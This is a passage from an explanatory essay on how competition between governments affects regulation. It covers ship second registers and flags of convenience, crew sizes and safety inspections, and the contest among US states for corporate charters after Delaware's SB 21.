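Sweden did not give way before Denmark, although it lost far more of its fleet. In Tenold's figures, reproduced in the table, the Swedish fleet shrank by 82 per cent between 1980 and 1987 and the Danish by 20 per cent. The size of the industry at home seems to have mattered more than lost business. Shipping had earned over 43 per cent of Norway's export revenue in the first two-thirds of the century, and Danes regarded it as a cornerstone of their economy. In Sweden it ranked fourth among export industries. Swedish owners had also already lost most of their ships, so they had few left to threaten to move, and Swedish unions could point to the ruling against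 Denmark.

Sweden did respond to the cost gap, however, by exempting sailors on foreign-going ships from income tax and paying owners 38,000 kronor for each seafarer they employed. Taxpayers therefore bore part of the cost of keeping Swedish crews. Norway now subsidizes seafarers in addition to having a second register. Most versions of the Norwegian grant are capped at 225,500 kroner per employee in 2026, according to the Norwegian Shipowners' Association.

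### The registers and the recovery

Norway's fleet came back quickly. Statistics Norway's *The Norwegian-controlled foreign registered merchant fleet* (2006) records 1,777 ships of 20.2 million gross tons in the country's two registers together in 1989. Cargo ships usually measure more in deadweight than in gross tons, so the fleet had at least doubled since 1987. But the long depression in shipping was also ending in the late 1980s, and owners would have bought more ships whatever parliament did.

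Owners' choice of flag shows the effect of the NIS more clearly. By Carlisle's figures, Norwegian owners kept about 58 per cent of their tonnage under the national flag in 1997, up from 38 per cent ten years before. A better market alone could have raised this share somewhat by making Norwegian crews affordable again, but then the ships should have returned to the ordinary register, which still required such crews. Instead, about 70 per cent of Norwegian-owned ships were in the NIS by the end of 1994. The market recovery probably explains much of the fleet's growth, but the NIS is probably why so much of the fleet flew the Norwegian flag.

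The number of ships in a second register exaggerates its success at bringing ships back, because some of them had never registered abroad. By 1990, a year after Germany opened its second register, 209 of the 276 ships in the German fleet had moved to it. Their owners got cheaper crews, but Germany might have kept those ships anyway.

Sweden, which had the same recovery in shipping but no second register, would be the natural comparison if so many of its shipping companies had not failed beforehand. Because of those failures, a weak Swedish recovery would prove little about registers.

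National sailors fared worse than the national fleets. The share of Norwegians among crews on the Norwegian International Ship Register (NIS) kept falling, and Filipinos took many of the jobs. But employment of Danish seafarers had increased by the early 1990s, according to a shipping journalist whom Carlisle cites. Denmark's tax exemption for seafarers is a plausible reason for the difference.

### Eleven second registers

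Carlisle's study covers eleven second registers that opened between 1984 and 1998. Some countries, such as Norway, opened theirs at home, while others used territories such as the Isle of Man or Madeira, because legislators found it easier to write lenient shipping law for an island than for the mainland. Belgium used landlocked Luxembourg. The study counts the Marshall Islands, a sovereign state closely tied to the United States, as the American second register. The table shows how much of each country's fleet was under foreign flags in 1997 and 2007, for the nine countries with figures.

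| Owners' country | Second register | Foreign-flagged in 1997 | Foreign-flagged in 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Isle of Man, 1984 | 75% | 64% |
| Netherlands | Netherlands Antilles, 1987 | 38% | 50% |
| Norway | NIS, 1987 | 42% | 71% |
| Denmark | DIS, 1988 | 43% | 55% |
| Germany | GIS, 1989 | 66% | 85% |
| France | Kerguelen, 1989 | 44% | 52% |
| Spain | Canary Islands, 1992 | 81% | 79% |
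| United States | Marshall Islands, 1992 | 73% | 53% |
| Italy | Italian second register, 1998 | 36% | 28% |

The foreign-flagged share rose in five countries and fell clearly in three. Carlisle concludes that the second registers "only partially succeeded" and did not entirely stop flagging out or the decline of the traditional fleets. Spain's second register did poorly at first, with only five ships after two years. Spanish shipowners had warned that the law was too cautious because half the crew still had to be European.

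These figures are a fairly harsh test, because most of the registers had been open for years by 1997, so the starting figure already included any early gains. Only Italy's opened later, and Italy's foreign-flagged share fell. That fall is not clear evidence about crew rules, because Italy's second register also cut the tax on profits from about 50 per cent to 7.4 per cent. The register required only six European crew members on each ship of the cruise company Costa Crociere, which moved six ships there from Liberia and expected its operating costs to stay about the same.

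### The competition afterwards

A government that matches its rivals' rules soon has to do so again. The Norwegian International Ship Register (NIS) had shrunk to 522 ships by 2014, and Norway then relaxed its limits on where its ships could trade. The register had grown to 600 ships by January 2018, as Marine Link's *Norwegian Flag Raised to 10-year High* (2018) reported, and to 744 by the end of 2024. In the first three months of 2025, four ships joined and 25 left, including 18 belonging to Norwegian companies, according to the Norwegian Maritime Authority's *Concerning development for the Norwegian-registered Fleet* (2025).

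Eleven of the 25 went to Madeira. Portugal had set up that register to stop its own ships from leaving, and in 2004 the register had 22 Portuguese-owned ships and 54 Italian-owned ones. Carlisle thought its success limited. HANSA's *Portugal becomes leading flag state for German shipowners* (2026) reports that it has since grown to almost 1,200 ships and become the leading flag for German owners. Norway's second register is therefore losing ships to Portugal's, which German owners now favour over Germany's own.

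Still, Norway's recent losses are smaller than the ship counts suggest. The NIS fell from 744 to 686 ships between the end of 2024 and January 2026, but its total tonnage hardly changed. By the autumn of 2026 the Norwegian Maritime Authority was reporting record tonnage amid strong demand for ships. The share of Norwegian-controlled ships flying a Norwegian flag was 44 per cent in 2018, 55 per cent at the start of 2025 and 52 per cent a year later, based on counts in the Norwegian Shipowners' Association's *Quarterly report* (2026). Over the longer run, Norway's fleet has not grown with the industry. It was 18.2 million gross tons in 2024, according to Statistics Norway's *The Norwegian Merchant Fleet*, less than in 1989, while the carrying capacity of the world fleet has roughly quadrupled since 1987.

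Norway kept its nationality rule for captains when it opened its crews to foreigners, and that rule may have contributed to the latest departures. *Russian captains' days numbered on Norwegian ships* (newsinenglish.no) reports that officials had waived the rule for many Russians, whose number on Norwegian-controlled ships peaked at 268. In November 2024, with Russia at war in Ukraine, the government restricted those waivers. *Spørsmål nr. 1795 til skriftlig besvarelse* (Fiskeri- og havministeren, 2026), a written answer to parliament from Norway's fisheries minister, lists the restriction among the possible causes of the decline, along with the end of social security agreements with Poland and Latvia. The minister did not propose to lift it.

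## What did competition between flags do to crew numbers and safety?

Flag states regulate the size of a ship's crew as well as its nationality. Minimum safe manning is the smallest crew, by number and qualification, that a flag state allows a ship to carry, and it is the closest thing in shipping to a human-decision requirement. Each flag state sets this minimum for its own ships. Smaller crews save owners wages, and an owner who thinks the minimum is too high can move the ship to another flag. Crew numbers are therefore a good place to check whether competition between governments weakens requirements to use people.

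Employing one fewer sailor saves less than hiring a low-wage crew, the saving that drove Norwegian ships to foreign flags. If a ship has a crew of 20 whose wages make up a quarter of its running costs, as on Norwegian ships in the 1980s, leaving out one sailor on average pay cuts those costs by a little over 1 per cent. Hiring a low-wage crew cut them by around a tenth. An owner would seldom change flag to employ one fewer sailor, but might well ask for a smaller crew when choosing a flag for other reasons.

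### How a flag state sets the minimum

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that regulates shipping, adopted its current principles of minimum safe manning in 2011, as Resolution A.1047(27). The owner lists the work the ship will involve, such as keeping watch, mooring, maintenance and fighting fires, and proposes a crew to do it. The flag state assesses the proposal, taking account of factors such as the ship's size, engines, automation and route. Once satisfied, it issues a minimum safe manning document, which states how many people of each rank the ship must carry.

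The resolution lists factors for governments to consider but gives no crew numbers. The Nautical Institute's *A Rough Guide to interpreting the Principles of Safe Manning* notes that there is no mathematical formula for turning the guidelines into a crew. For example, the guidelines call for enough people to cope with peak workload. One government might take that to mean a busy day in port, and another might take it to mean three ports in two days with a storm between them. They could approve different crews for identical ships and both say they had followed the resolution. Its principles are also not binding, and the owner always proposes the first figure.

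### Crews on 3,969 ships

The best comparison of actual crews is *An Analysis of Crewing Levels* (Winchester, Sampson and Shelly, 2006), a Cardiff University study whose data are now more than twenty years old. The study used crew lists from 1,054 tankers and 2,915 dry cargo ships that called at selected ports around the world in March 2003. It grouped the ships by whether their register was open, national or second.

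Bigger ships need more people, so a simple average for each type of register would mostly reflect the size of its ships. The researchers divided the ships into eight size bands, adjusting the limits until size had almost no effect on crew numbers within a band. They tested whether the average crew differed between registers in each band. The age of the ship made no difference. The table gives the averages for the four smaller bands, which had most of the clear differences.

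| Ship type and size, gross tons | Open | National | Second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tankers, 1,000–2,999 | 12.2 | 12.2 | 10.0 |
| Tankers, 3,000–4,999 | 16.3 | 15.4 | 13.1 |
| Tankers, 5,000–9,999 | 19.1 | 15.9 | 16.0 |
| Tankers, 10,000–19,999 | 23.2 | 22.4 | 22.0 |
| Dry cargo, 1,000–2,999 | 9.2 | 11.0 | 6.9 |
| Dry cargo, 3,000–4,999 | 13.4 | 14.7 | 10.2 |
| Dry cargo, 5,000–9,999 | 17.8 | 18.4 | 16.0 |
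| Dry cargo, 10,000–19,999 | 20.6 | 22.0 | 19.9 |

Ships on second registers tended to have the smallest crews. Tankers of 3,000 to 4,999 gross tons carried an average of 13.1 people under a second register, 15.4 under a national flag and 16.3 under an open one. The gap between second registers and each of the others was statistically significant, but the gap between open and national flags was not.

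Open registers had larger crews than national flags on some ships and smaller crews on others, which only partly fits their reputation. Their tankers of 5,000 to 9,999 tons had about three more people than national-flag tankers, a significant difference. On dry cargo ships, national flags had significantly larger crews in three of the four size bands in the table. Above 20,000 tons, the average total crew did not differ significantly by register for either type of ship.

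Winchester and colleagues suggest that tanker owners used cheap labour to afford bigger crews, because safety matters so much in their trade. Owners of dry cargo ships, whose customers and regulators worried less about safety, may have cut wages and crew sizes. The researchers were surprised by their findings on the second registers, and tentatively suggest that owners who moved there had cut jobs as well as replacing expensive sailors with cheaper ones.

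Cost may be part of the reason, because second registers often still required some European crew, particularly officers, and an owner saves more by cutting an expensive job than a cheap one. Consistent with this, second-register tankers had the lowest average number of officers, or tied for it, in seven of the eight size bands. But cost does not explain why dry cargo ships of 50,000 to 99,999 tons had more officers under second registers than under other flags.

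Some of the differences may be due to chance. Officers, other crew and total crew were compared separately for two ship types and eight size bands, which makes 48 tests. With the usual 5 per cent threshold, two or three would look significant by chance even if flags had no effect. A few groups were also tiny. For example, only 12 dry cargo ships of 3,000 to 4,999 tons were from second registers. Still, chance is unlikely to explain why ships on second registers had small crews in several neighbouring size bands and for both ship types.

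Data from one month cannot show that the flag caused the difference. Owners of highly automated ships, or of ships on short and simple routes, may have preferred second registers. The study also compared second-register ships with national-flag ships worldwide, so it compared ships in the Norwegian International Ship Register with Indian ships as well as with ships on Norway's ordinary register. Crew lists also do not show the legal minimum, since owners may carry more people than the flag state requires.

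The snapshot has another limit that matters more for the race to the bottom. The similar crew sizes on large ships might mean that competition had no effect, or that it had already pushed every flag down to the same low number. Telling these apart would require crew lists for the same kinds of ship over several decades and a way to account for automation, which was reducing crews anyway.

### How officials approve crews, and how crews record their rest

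Baumler, De Klerk and colleagues (2020) held 71 interviews with 81 people for *A Culture of Adjustment*, a study from the World Maritime University in Sweden. The interviewees included sailors, port inspectors, shipping company representatives and accident investigators. One inspector, who had worked for several flag states, said that governments are supposed to verify the crew size an owner proposes before approving it, but usually "simply agree for suggestion from the owner".

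Another interviewee had approved crew sizes for a European government. Refusing a company's proposal meant facing the company, the union and the official's own administration, which might have accepted the same number a month earlier. The official would try adding a condition, such as no sailing at night, but would eventually accept a crew that had seemed too small. When officials approve crews this way, the human decision is nominal, because a government employee signs for a number that the owner has chosen.

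Baumler and colleagues blame competition for part of this. In their account, flag states want more ships on their registers and owners want small crews, so a low crew minimum gives a flag a commercial advantage. They base this on interviews and earlier research. Comparing the minimums that different governments set for similar ships, which they did not do, would be a much better test of whether flags undercut one another.

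Small crews also make it hard to obey the limits on working hours. International rules allow a sailor to work 14 hours a day and 91 hours a week, or 98 hours a week for short periods under an exception. On many ships, only two people share the watch, alternating six hours on and six hours off. They have to eat, wash and do paperwork in their six hours off, so neither gets six hours' sleep. According to one interviewee, some governments forbid this pattern on their own ships but would not fight other flag states over it at the IMO, where proposals to ban it have failed.

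Many crews deal with the problem by falsifying their rest records. One sailor recorded a breach of the rest rules, but the captain removed it at the end of the month. In other cases an officer filled in everybody's hours, or the software nudged crews towards compliant entries. Of the 20 sailors interviewed, 17 blamed falsified records on a shortage of crew. Port inspectors told Baumler and colleagues that they routinely looked at the rest records but rarely checked whether they were accurate.

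The ITF Seafarers' Trust, a charity linked to the International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF), a global union federation, paid for the study and published its summary. The interviewees were not a random sample, so the results cannot be used to estimate what share of ships falsify their records. Sailors and their unions complained about small crews, but so did shipowners' representatives, against their apparent interest.

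Winchester and colleagues cite a 1996 analysis of 179 United States Coast Guard reports, in which fatigue contributed to 16 per cent of serious ship accidents and 33 per cent of personal injuries. Neither they nor Baumler and colleagues measured whether ships under flags that approve smaller crews have more accidents.

### The unions' charge and the owners' reply

The ITF has campaigned against flags of convenience for more than 75 years. It argues that their growth has weakened the IMO and wants governments to enforce the Law of the Sea convention's requirement for a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag. The charge that these flags approve whatever owners propose is part of a broader complaint about lax regulation. In Marine Link's *ITF Backs US Investigation into Flags of Convenience, Calls for Industry-Wide Accountability* (2025), a union leader accuses them of creating "permissive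 environments" for unscrupulous owners.

The Federal Maritime Commission, an American agency that oversees shipping in the country's foreign trade, opened an inquiry in May 2025 with its *Investigation Into Flags of Convenience and Unfavorable Conditions* (2025). According to gCaptain's *U.S. FMC Launches Investigation into Flags of Convenience Amid Growing Safety Concerns*, the commission described a "race to the bottom" among flag states. In *Testimony of Chairman DiBella before Congress*, given for the 2027 budget, DiBella said that flags of convenience had compromised safety, but that the commission was still reviewing the comments it had received and deciding what to do next.

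In its reply to the commission, the International Chamber of Shipping (2025), which represents national shipowners' associations, accepts that the growth of open registers in the 1980s raised legitimate concerns, but argues that governments have since dealt with them. The six largest open registers, which hold about 60 per cent of the world fleet, have ratified all the main conventions on safety, pollution, training and working conditions. The chamber also corrects the commission's example of the *Dali*, the container ship involved in the 2024 Baltimore disaster. The ship had once been under the Marshall Islands flag, but was registered in Singapore at the time.

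The chamber's point about wages is fair. Owners of ships in open registers often sign agreements with the ITF, partly to avoid boycotts by dockworkers, and ordinary sailors covered by these agreements can earn more than they would on ships flying the flags of developing countries such as India or Bangladesh. The chamber adds that the agreements bring the ITF money, so the unions have an interest in this argument too.

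But the two sides are partly talking about different things. A ship can have too few people on board even if its flag state has ratified a convention, it has passed an inspection and its crew earn more than the minimum wage. The chamber gives no figures on crew size and does not answer the inspector who said that flag states usually accept the owner's crew number.

### How ports check foreign ships

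The chamber relies heavily on port state control, the inspection of foreign ships by the country whose port they enter. This gives other governments a way to act against a ship without the cooperation of its flag state. In Europe it works roughly as follows:

1. The port authority looks up the ship's risk profile, which depends on such things as its age, type, inspection history and flag. Riskier ships get more frequent inspections.
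2. An inspector goes on board, checks the certificates and the general condition of the ship, and looks at the watch schedule and rest records.
3. If there are clear grounds for thinking that the ship breaks an international rule, the inspector examines it in more detail.
4. The inspector records any faults and tells the crew when to correct them. If a fault is serious enough, the inspector detains the ship until it is safe to leave.
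5. The result goes into a shared database, where it affects the ship's risk profile and its flag's record.

A detained ship earns nothing. The International Chamber of Shipping adds that customers study inspection results before hiring a ship, and that a flag's poor record may raise insurance premiums. Owners therefore have a reason to avoid the most permissive flags, even if registration there costs less.

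The political scientist Elizabeth DeSombre argued in *Flagging Standards* (2006) that open registers often began with low standards to attract owners, then raised some of them when ports, unions and others found ways to exclude or penalize substandard ships. Traditional shipping countries meanwhile loosened their own rules, partly through second registers. The result was a "race to the middle", with standards above those of the early open registers but below those the traditional shipping countries had once enforced.

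Recent inspection results support the first half of her argument. European countries and Canada coordinate their ship inspections through the Paris Memorandum of Understanding (Paris MoU), which puts each flag with at least 30 inspections over three years on a white, grey or black list (*2025 Performance lists*, 2026). The inspection and detention counts in the table come from Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

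| Flag | Inspections, 2023–2025 | Detentions | Share detained | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 1,163 | 15 | 1.3% | White |
| Norway | 1,742 | 23 | 1.3% | White |
| Marshall Islands | 5,166 | 167 | 3.2% | White |
| Liberia | 6,319 | 276 | 4.4% | White |
| Panama | 5,731 | 338 | 5.9% | White |
| South Korea | 219 | 9 | 4.1% | Grey |
| Comoros | 254 | 59 | 23.2% | Black |
| Tanzania | 205 | 59 | 28.8% | Black |
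| Cameroon | 138 | 44 | 31.9% | Black |

The lists start from a standard of 7 per cent of inspections ending in detention, then allow for luck. To be on the white list, a flag with N inspections must have fewer detentions than about

0.07N − 0.5 − 1.645 × √(0.07 × 0.93 × N)

Panama's limit for the white list was 369 detentions, and it had 338. South Korea's limit was between eight and nine, and it had nine. South Korea is therefore on the grey list even though its detention rate is lower than Liberia's, because 219 inspections are too few to rule out luck as the reason for the low rate. The white list is also not very selective. Hansa's *Paris MoU sees an increase in the number of ships detained* counts 40 white flags out of 69.

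The large open registers rank well above the worst flags. Marine Link's *ICS Publishes 2025-2026 Flag State Performance Table* (2026) reports that the shipowners' own ratings give the Bahamas, Liberia, the Marshall Islands, Malta and Panama at most one negative mark each on 19 criteria. But Liberia and Panama have more than three times Norway's detention rate, so even flags well above the worst differ considerably.

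Competition between flags seems to have raised standards in Panama, since a place on the white list helps a register attract owners. In its 2025 reply, the chamber named Panama among the flags "consistently" on the white lists, but Panama had lost its place on the Paris list and regained it only in July 2026. The Maritime Executive's *Panama Ship Registry Returns to Paris MoU “White List”* reports that the register removed ships and improved its administration after coming under pressure from competitors and from critics of its substandard ships.

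This pressure works poorly for crew numbers. An inspector can see that a lifeboat will not launch, and the same international standard applies whatever the flag. But he normally checks crew size against the manning document, which the flag state wrote. A ship with 12 people passes if the document requires 12, even if another government would have required 14. Norway and Denmark have two of the best detention records in Europe, and both have second registers, the type of register that had the smallest crews in 2003. A low detention rate does not prove that their crews are large enough, although they may be.

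### The flags at the bottom

Some flags still have poor safety records despite the race to the middle. The Paris MoU rates Comoros, Tanzania and Cameroon as very high risk, and inspectors detained their ships in roughly a quarter to a third of inspections. Inspectors target risky ships, which raises these rates somewhat, but not enough to explain the gap with other flags. The ten flags on the black list had 2,424 inspections in total, compared with 6,319 for Liberia alone. These counts understate the black-listed flags' worldwide importance, because ships that expect trouble in European ports can trade elsewhere.

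Fraudulent registries sell certificates in the name of a country that never authorized them or never registered the ship. No flag state is then responsible for the seafarers on board, and nobody with legal authority has approved the number of crew. The International Chamber of Shipping calls fraudulent registration an important concern and says such ships are unlikely to comply fully with safety standards.

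Some of the demand comes from the dark fleet, ships that evade sanctions, safety rules or insurance costs. The fleet has grown largely because of Western sanctions on Russia. Not every ship that carries sanctioned oil is breaking international law, since only United Nations sanctions apply everywhere. The chamber also worries that new registers may be helping the dark fleet. The IMO published advice on fraudulent registration in 2019, and in March 2025 its legal committee agreed to draw up guidelines on registering ships.

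These ships are weak evidence about crew costs, because their owners mainly want to hide cargoes or avoid sanctions. But they show that a market for flags with almost no regulation can survive beside a much larger market for flags with moderate standards. Port inspections keep most owners away from the least regulated flags by making them expensive to use, but inspections have much less effect on owners whose customers do not care about a ship's record and whose ships visit ports that rarely inspect them.

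### A human master, possibly ashore

Crew rules must now cover ships that may have nobody aboard. In May 2026 the IMO adopted a safety code for autonomous and remotely operated cargo ships, which took effect on 1 July. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), the code is voluntary for now. The IMO expects governments to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030, after gaining experience with the voluntary one, and plans to bring it into force in January 2032.

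The Law of the Sea convention left open whether a ship's master has to be human. The code, whose text is in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026), provides that "there should be a human master responsible", however the ship operates, and that the master should be able to intervene when necessary. The master may work from a remote operations centre on land unless anyone is on board, in which case the master should be there too. Several masters may take turns during a voyage, but only one should be responsible at a time.

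Governments have therefore agreed on a human role before many crewless ships exist and before flags have had much chance to compete by dropping it. Under the code, a ship's autonomous safety certificate also lapses when the ship changes flag, and the new flag state should issue another only when fully satisfied that the ship complies.

The number of people is much less settled. Under the code, flag states set the minimum crew for the ship and the operations centre under the same resolution they use for ordinary ships, with the same room for leniency. Remote operators need qualifications at least equal to the international standard for seafarers, and the minimum crew should allow for fatigue and emergencies. But the chapter on manning doesn't limit how many ships one master may be responsible for. If one flag state allowed a master to take charge of two ships and another allowed ten, both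 could say that every ship had a human master, and owners would have a new reason to prefer one flag to the other.

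## Did competition for company charters lower legal standards?

Companies can change the law that governs them about as easily as ships can change flags, and American states have competed for their charters since the late nineteenth century. Most of the rules involved protect shareholders from the people who run the company, and few concern whether those people are human. But economists have tested the effects of this competition far more thoroughly than the effects of competition for ship registrations, and a new round began in 2024.

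### How a company chooses its law

Under the internal affairs doctrine, the law of the state where a company is incorporated governs relations among its directors, officers and shareholders. That law determines who may sit on the board, what shareholders vote on and when they can sue a director for self-dealing. The doctrine does not cover the company's dealings with outsiders. For example, a Delaware company with a factory in Ohio must follow Ohio's wage and pollution rules at that factory.

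To change a company's legal home, the board usually proposes a new state, the shareholders approve it, and the company files papers in both states. Its staff, offices and contracts stay as they were. *DExit Trends*, a count of such moves by the consulting firm Analysis Group, lists Dell's move from Delaware to Texas in June 2026. Dell's headquarters were already in Texas.

Governments don't have to apply the law of the place where a company is registered. Germany traditionally applied the law of the place where a company had its real headquarters, so a German business gained little by registering abroad. In 1999 the European Court of Justice ruled in the *Centros* case that member states must accept companies registered elsewhere in the Union, even those that do no business where they are registered. Many German founders then registered British companies, which needed almost no starting capital,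 while the standard German limited company needed €25,000. Germany had kept its capital rule for decades while foreign registration was of little use, but in 2008 it introduced a version of the limited company that needs one euro.

### New Jersey and Delaware

When New York loosened its company law in the 1890s, it was trying to match New Jersey. From 1889 New Jersey let companies own shares in other companies, which most states restricted. This was valuable because courts were breaking up trusts, in which competing firms handed control to common trustees. A New Jersey company could instead combine those firms by buying their shares. Standard Oil and United States Steel both used New Jersey charters, and by the early 1900s the fees and taxes from companies had allowed the state to pay off its debt.

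Delaware copied most of New Jersey's company law in 1899 and charged less. It remained the smaller rival until 1913, when Governor Woodrow Wilson of New Jersey signed seven antitrust laws known as the Seven Sisters. The laws stopped New Jersey companies from buying up their competitors, and the freedom to do so had been the main attraction of a New Jersey charter. New companies incorporated in Delaware instead. New Jersey had repealed the laws by 1920, but the business did not come back.

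The episode fits most of the feared sequence, since New Jersey tightened a standard, lost companies and revenue, and then gave way. But Delaware was already cheaper, so the 1913 laws may not explain the whole shift. Companies with existing charters were also slow to leave. ExxonMobil kept its 1882 New Jersey charter until July 2026, when it moved to Texas (Walter 2026, *ExxonMobil Left New Jersey for Texas*).

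### Whether managers or investors choose

William Cary's 1974 attack on Delaware started from the premise that managers decide where to incorporate and shareholders usually approve what managers propose. He argued that managers will therefore pick the state that protects them best, and that a state that wants their fees will offer that protection. Cary supported this argument by reading Delaware's statutes and court decisions, but he did not measure what shareholders had lost.

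Ralph Winter, a Yale law professor, replied in 1977 that Cary had left out the capital market. If Delaware law let managers take money from shareholders, investors would pay less for shares in Delaware companies. Those companies would then find it harder to raise money, and a bidder could buy one cheaply and dismiss its managers. Managers who want to keep their jobs therefore have reason to choose a state whose law investors like.

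Roberta Romano developed this argument in *The Genius of American Corporate Law* (1993). She reviewed studies of share prices when companies announced that they were reincorporating in another state, usually Delaware. Prices generally rose a little or hardly changed, which is hard to reconcile with Cary's view. But companies often reincorporate as part of a larger plan, such as a series of acquisitions, so the price change may reflect investors' opinion of the plan.

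Lucian Bebchuk of Harvard Law School accepted Winter's reply in 1992 for some rules and rejected it for others. Suppose a lax rule lets a manager take a private gain G and reduces the value of the company by L, and the manager owns a fraction s of the shares. The manager's own shares lose sL, so the lax rule pays if

G > sL

If a manager owns 1 per cent of a $10 billion company, a rule that is worth $20 million to the manager and costs the company $50 million reduces the value of the manager's own shares by only $500,000. The company loses half of one per cent of its value, far too little to attract a takeover bid. Winter's argument works for rules that offer managers little personally, such as the procedure for calling a meeting, but it works badly for rules on self-dealing, where managers can gain a lot, and for rules on resisting takeovers, which can weaken the threat that is supposed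 to discipline managers.

Bebchuk added that competition also fails when a rule protects people who own no shares. If a lax rule harms creditors or customers but saves the company money, the share price may rise, so Winter's mechanism does not protect them. Many rules requiring human decision-makers also protect people who are not shareholders.

The inequality also implies that the most informative choices are those of founders who are about to sell shares to the public for the first time. They own most of the company, so s is large and they bear most of the cost of a law that investors dislike. Managers who own 1 per cent of an established company have a much weaker incentive to avoid such a law.

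### Tests of the Delaware premium

In *Does Delaware Law Improve Firm Value?* (2001), Robert Daines tested whether investors value Delaware law, using data from 1981 to 1996 to compare public companies incorporated in Delaware with similar companies incorporated elsewhere. He measured value by Tobin's Q, which is a company's market value divided by roughly what it would cost to replace its assets. After adjusting for size, industry, profitability and other differences, he found that Delaware companies were worth up to 5 per cent more. They were also more likely to receive takeover bids, which might explain their higher value.

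Better companies may prefer Delaware, in which case its law would not be the cause. Daines found similar results among companies that had never moved, but this answers only part of the objection.

Guhan Subramanian (2004) extended the period to 2002 in *The Disappearing Delaware Effect*. Small Delaware companies were worth 2 to 3 per cent more than comparable companies from 1991 to 1996, but not afterwards. Larger companies, which made up 98 per cent of his sample by size, had no premium in any year from 1991 onwards. These results only weakly support the claim that competition improved the law.

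Cary's argument seems to predict that Delaware companies would be worth less, but neither study found that they were. Defenders of Cary can answer that, as with the crew lists from 2003, comparing competitors cannot show whether competition has lowered the standard for all of them.

In *The Myth of State Competition in Corporate Law*, Marcel Kahan and Ehud Kamar (2002) questioned whether states competed much at all. Most states based their taxes on business done within the state, so a public company that merely incorporated there would bring in very little. Other states also hadn't built a court comparable to Delaware's Court of Chancery, where judges who specialize in company law decide cases without a jury. On their account, Delaware had held a near-monopoly since New Jersey's mistake, and most legislatures had no financial reason to challenge it.

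Even without a serious rival, Delaware could still respond to companies. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), its Supreme Court held directors personally liable for approving a sale too hastily. The legislature responded the next year by letting companies exempt directors from damages for carelessness, and most other states soon passed similar laws. These laws alone do not prove that the other states feared losing companies, because directors' insurance was becoming scarce everywhere at the time, which gave all the states a reason to act.

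### Texas, Nevada and Senate Bill 21

The current competition for company charters began in January 2024, when Delaware's Court of Chancery struck down Elon Musk's 2018 pay package at Tesla, worth about $56 billion. Musk told people never to incorporate in Delaware, and Tesla moved its incorporation to Texas in June. Delaware's Supreme Court later reversed the decision.

CNBC (2025) used public records to reconstruct how Delaware's government reacted when a larger company seemed likely to follow. On 31 January 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Meta, the owner of Facebook, was considering leaving. The next day Matt Meyer, the new governor, met lawyers whose firms had represented Meta, Musk and Tesla. He invited Meta's corporate secretary to another meeting the day after. On 17 February the Senate majority leader introduced Senate Bill 21 (SB 21). Its drafters, including a law firm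 whose clients included Musk and Tesla, bypassed the state bar committee that normally drafts changes to company law.

The bill passed the Senate without opposition and the House 32 to 7, according to WHYY's *Delaware Gov. Meyer signs corporate law overhaul legislation*. Governor Meyer signed it on 25 March, 53 days after the report about Meta.

SB 21 made it harder for outside shareholders to challenge deals between a company and the person who controls it. For example, a founder who controls a public company might sell it another business he owns, and the other shareholders might suspect that the price is too high. Delaware's Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that such a deal could avoid close review only if independent directors and a majority of the other shareholders had both approved it. SB 21 requires only one of these approvals for most deals, though a buyout of the other shareholders still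 needs both. Courts cannot undo a deal that qualifies or award damages over it.

The law also narrowed shareholders' right to inspect company records, which they use to look for evidence before suing. Shareholders had been using that right to investigate Meta. According to CNBC, any claims they filed after 17 February would fall under the new law. Critics called it the "billionaires' bill", and large investors, including the Californian pension fund CalPERS, opposed it.

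Opponents then argued in court that the legislature had unconstitutionally taken power from the Court of Chancery and cancelled claims that shareholders already had. The Delaware Supreme Court unanimously rejected both arguments on 27 February 2026 in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy* (Paul, Weiss, *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds DGCL 144 Amendments*, 2026).

Delaware's rivals were changing their laws too. Texas had opened a specialized business court in September 2024, and Nevada expanded its protections for directors and officers, according to *Is “DExit” real?* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026). In May and June 2025 Texas wrote into statute the principle that courts should not second-guess directors' honest business decisions. It also let public companies require shareholders to own a minimum stake of up to 3 per cent before suing directors on the company's behalf. At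 a company worth $500 billion, 3 per cent is $15 billion of shares, so very few investors could sue alone.

In 2025, three states loosened their rules within a few months, all wanting to attract or keep companies. Kahan and Kamar's account no longer describes Texas or Nevada well. SB 21 clearly reduced one kind of legal protection, but it is harder to establish whether this left shareholders worse off, because lawsuits also cost companies money, and shareholders bear much of that cost.

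### How many companies left

Analysis Group counted 33 public companies worth at least $250 million that moved their incorporation from Delaware to another state between January 2024 and 1 July 2026, and five that moved to Delaware. ISS Governance's *The U.S. Reincorporation Race* found that 2,686 of the 4,297 American companies it covered, or 62.5 per cent, were incorporated in Delaware. The 33 departures equal about 1.2 per cent of those 2,686 companies, but the ISS count includes some smaller companies. If Delaware also has 62.5 per cent of the 3,579 listed companies above Analysis Group's size limit, the share that left is about 1.5 per cent.

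The departures look more serious when measured by value. The nine largest companies to leave were together worth over $1.1 trillion when they moved, and Tesla accounted for half of that. The pace has also increased. Twelve companies left in the first half of 2026, seven for Texas and five for Nevada, compared with 21 in the previous two years.

Most companies going public still choose Delaware, and their founders, who are selling shares for the first time, have the strongest reason to care what investors think of the law. Delaware's share of these companies fell from over 80 per cent in 2022–2024 to 77 per cent in 2025, then rose to 87 per cent in the first half of 2026. By value, its share in those six months was only 7 per cent, because SpaceX, which went public at $1.77 trillion, chose Texas.

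Shareholder votes give some evidence on the dispute between Winter and Bebchuk. The table shows eight of the departures, using Analysis Group's figures.

| Company | Moved to | Value at the move | Largest holder's votes | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | Texas | $582bn | 22% | 63% |
| Coinbase | Texas | $68bn | 49% | No meeting |
| Roblox | Nevada | $59bn | 61% | 70% |
| Trade Desk | Nevada | $58bn | 49% | 74% |
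| Simon Property Group | Indiana | $53bn | 14% | 53% |
| FirstCash | Texas | $10bn | 11% | 54% |
| ArcBest | Texas | $3bn | 15% | 63% |
| Dream Finders Homes | Texas | $1bn | 84% | 86% |

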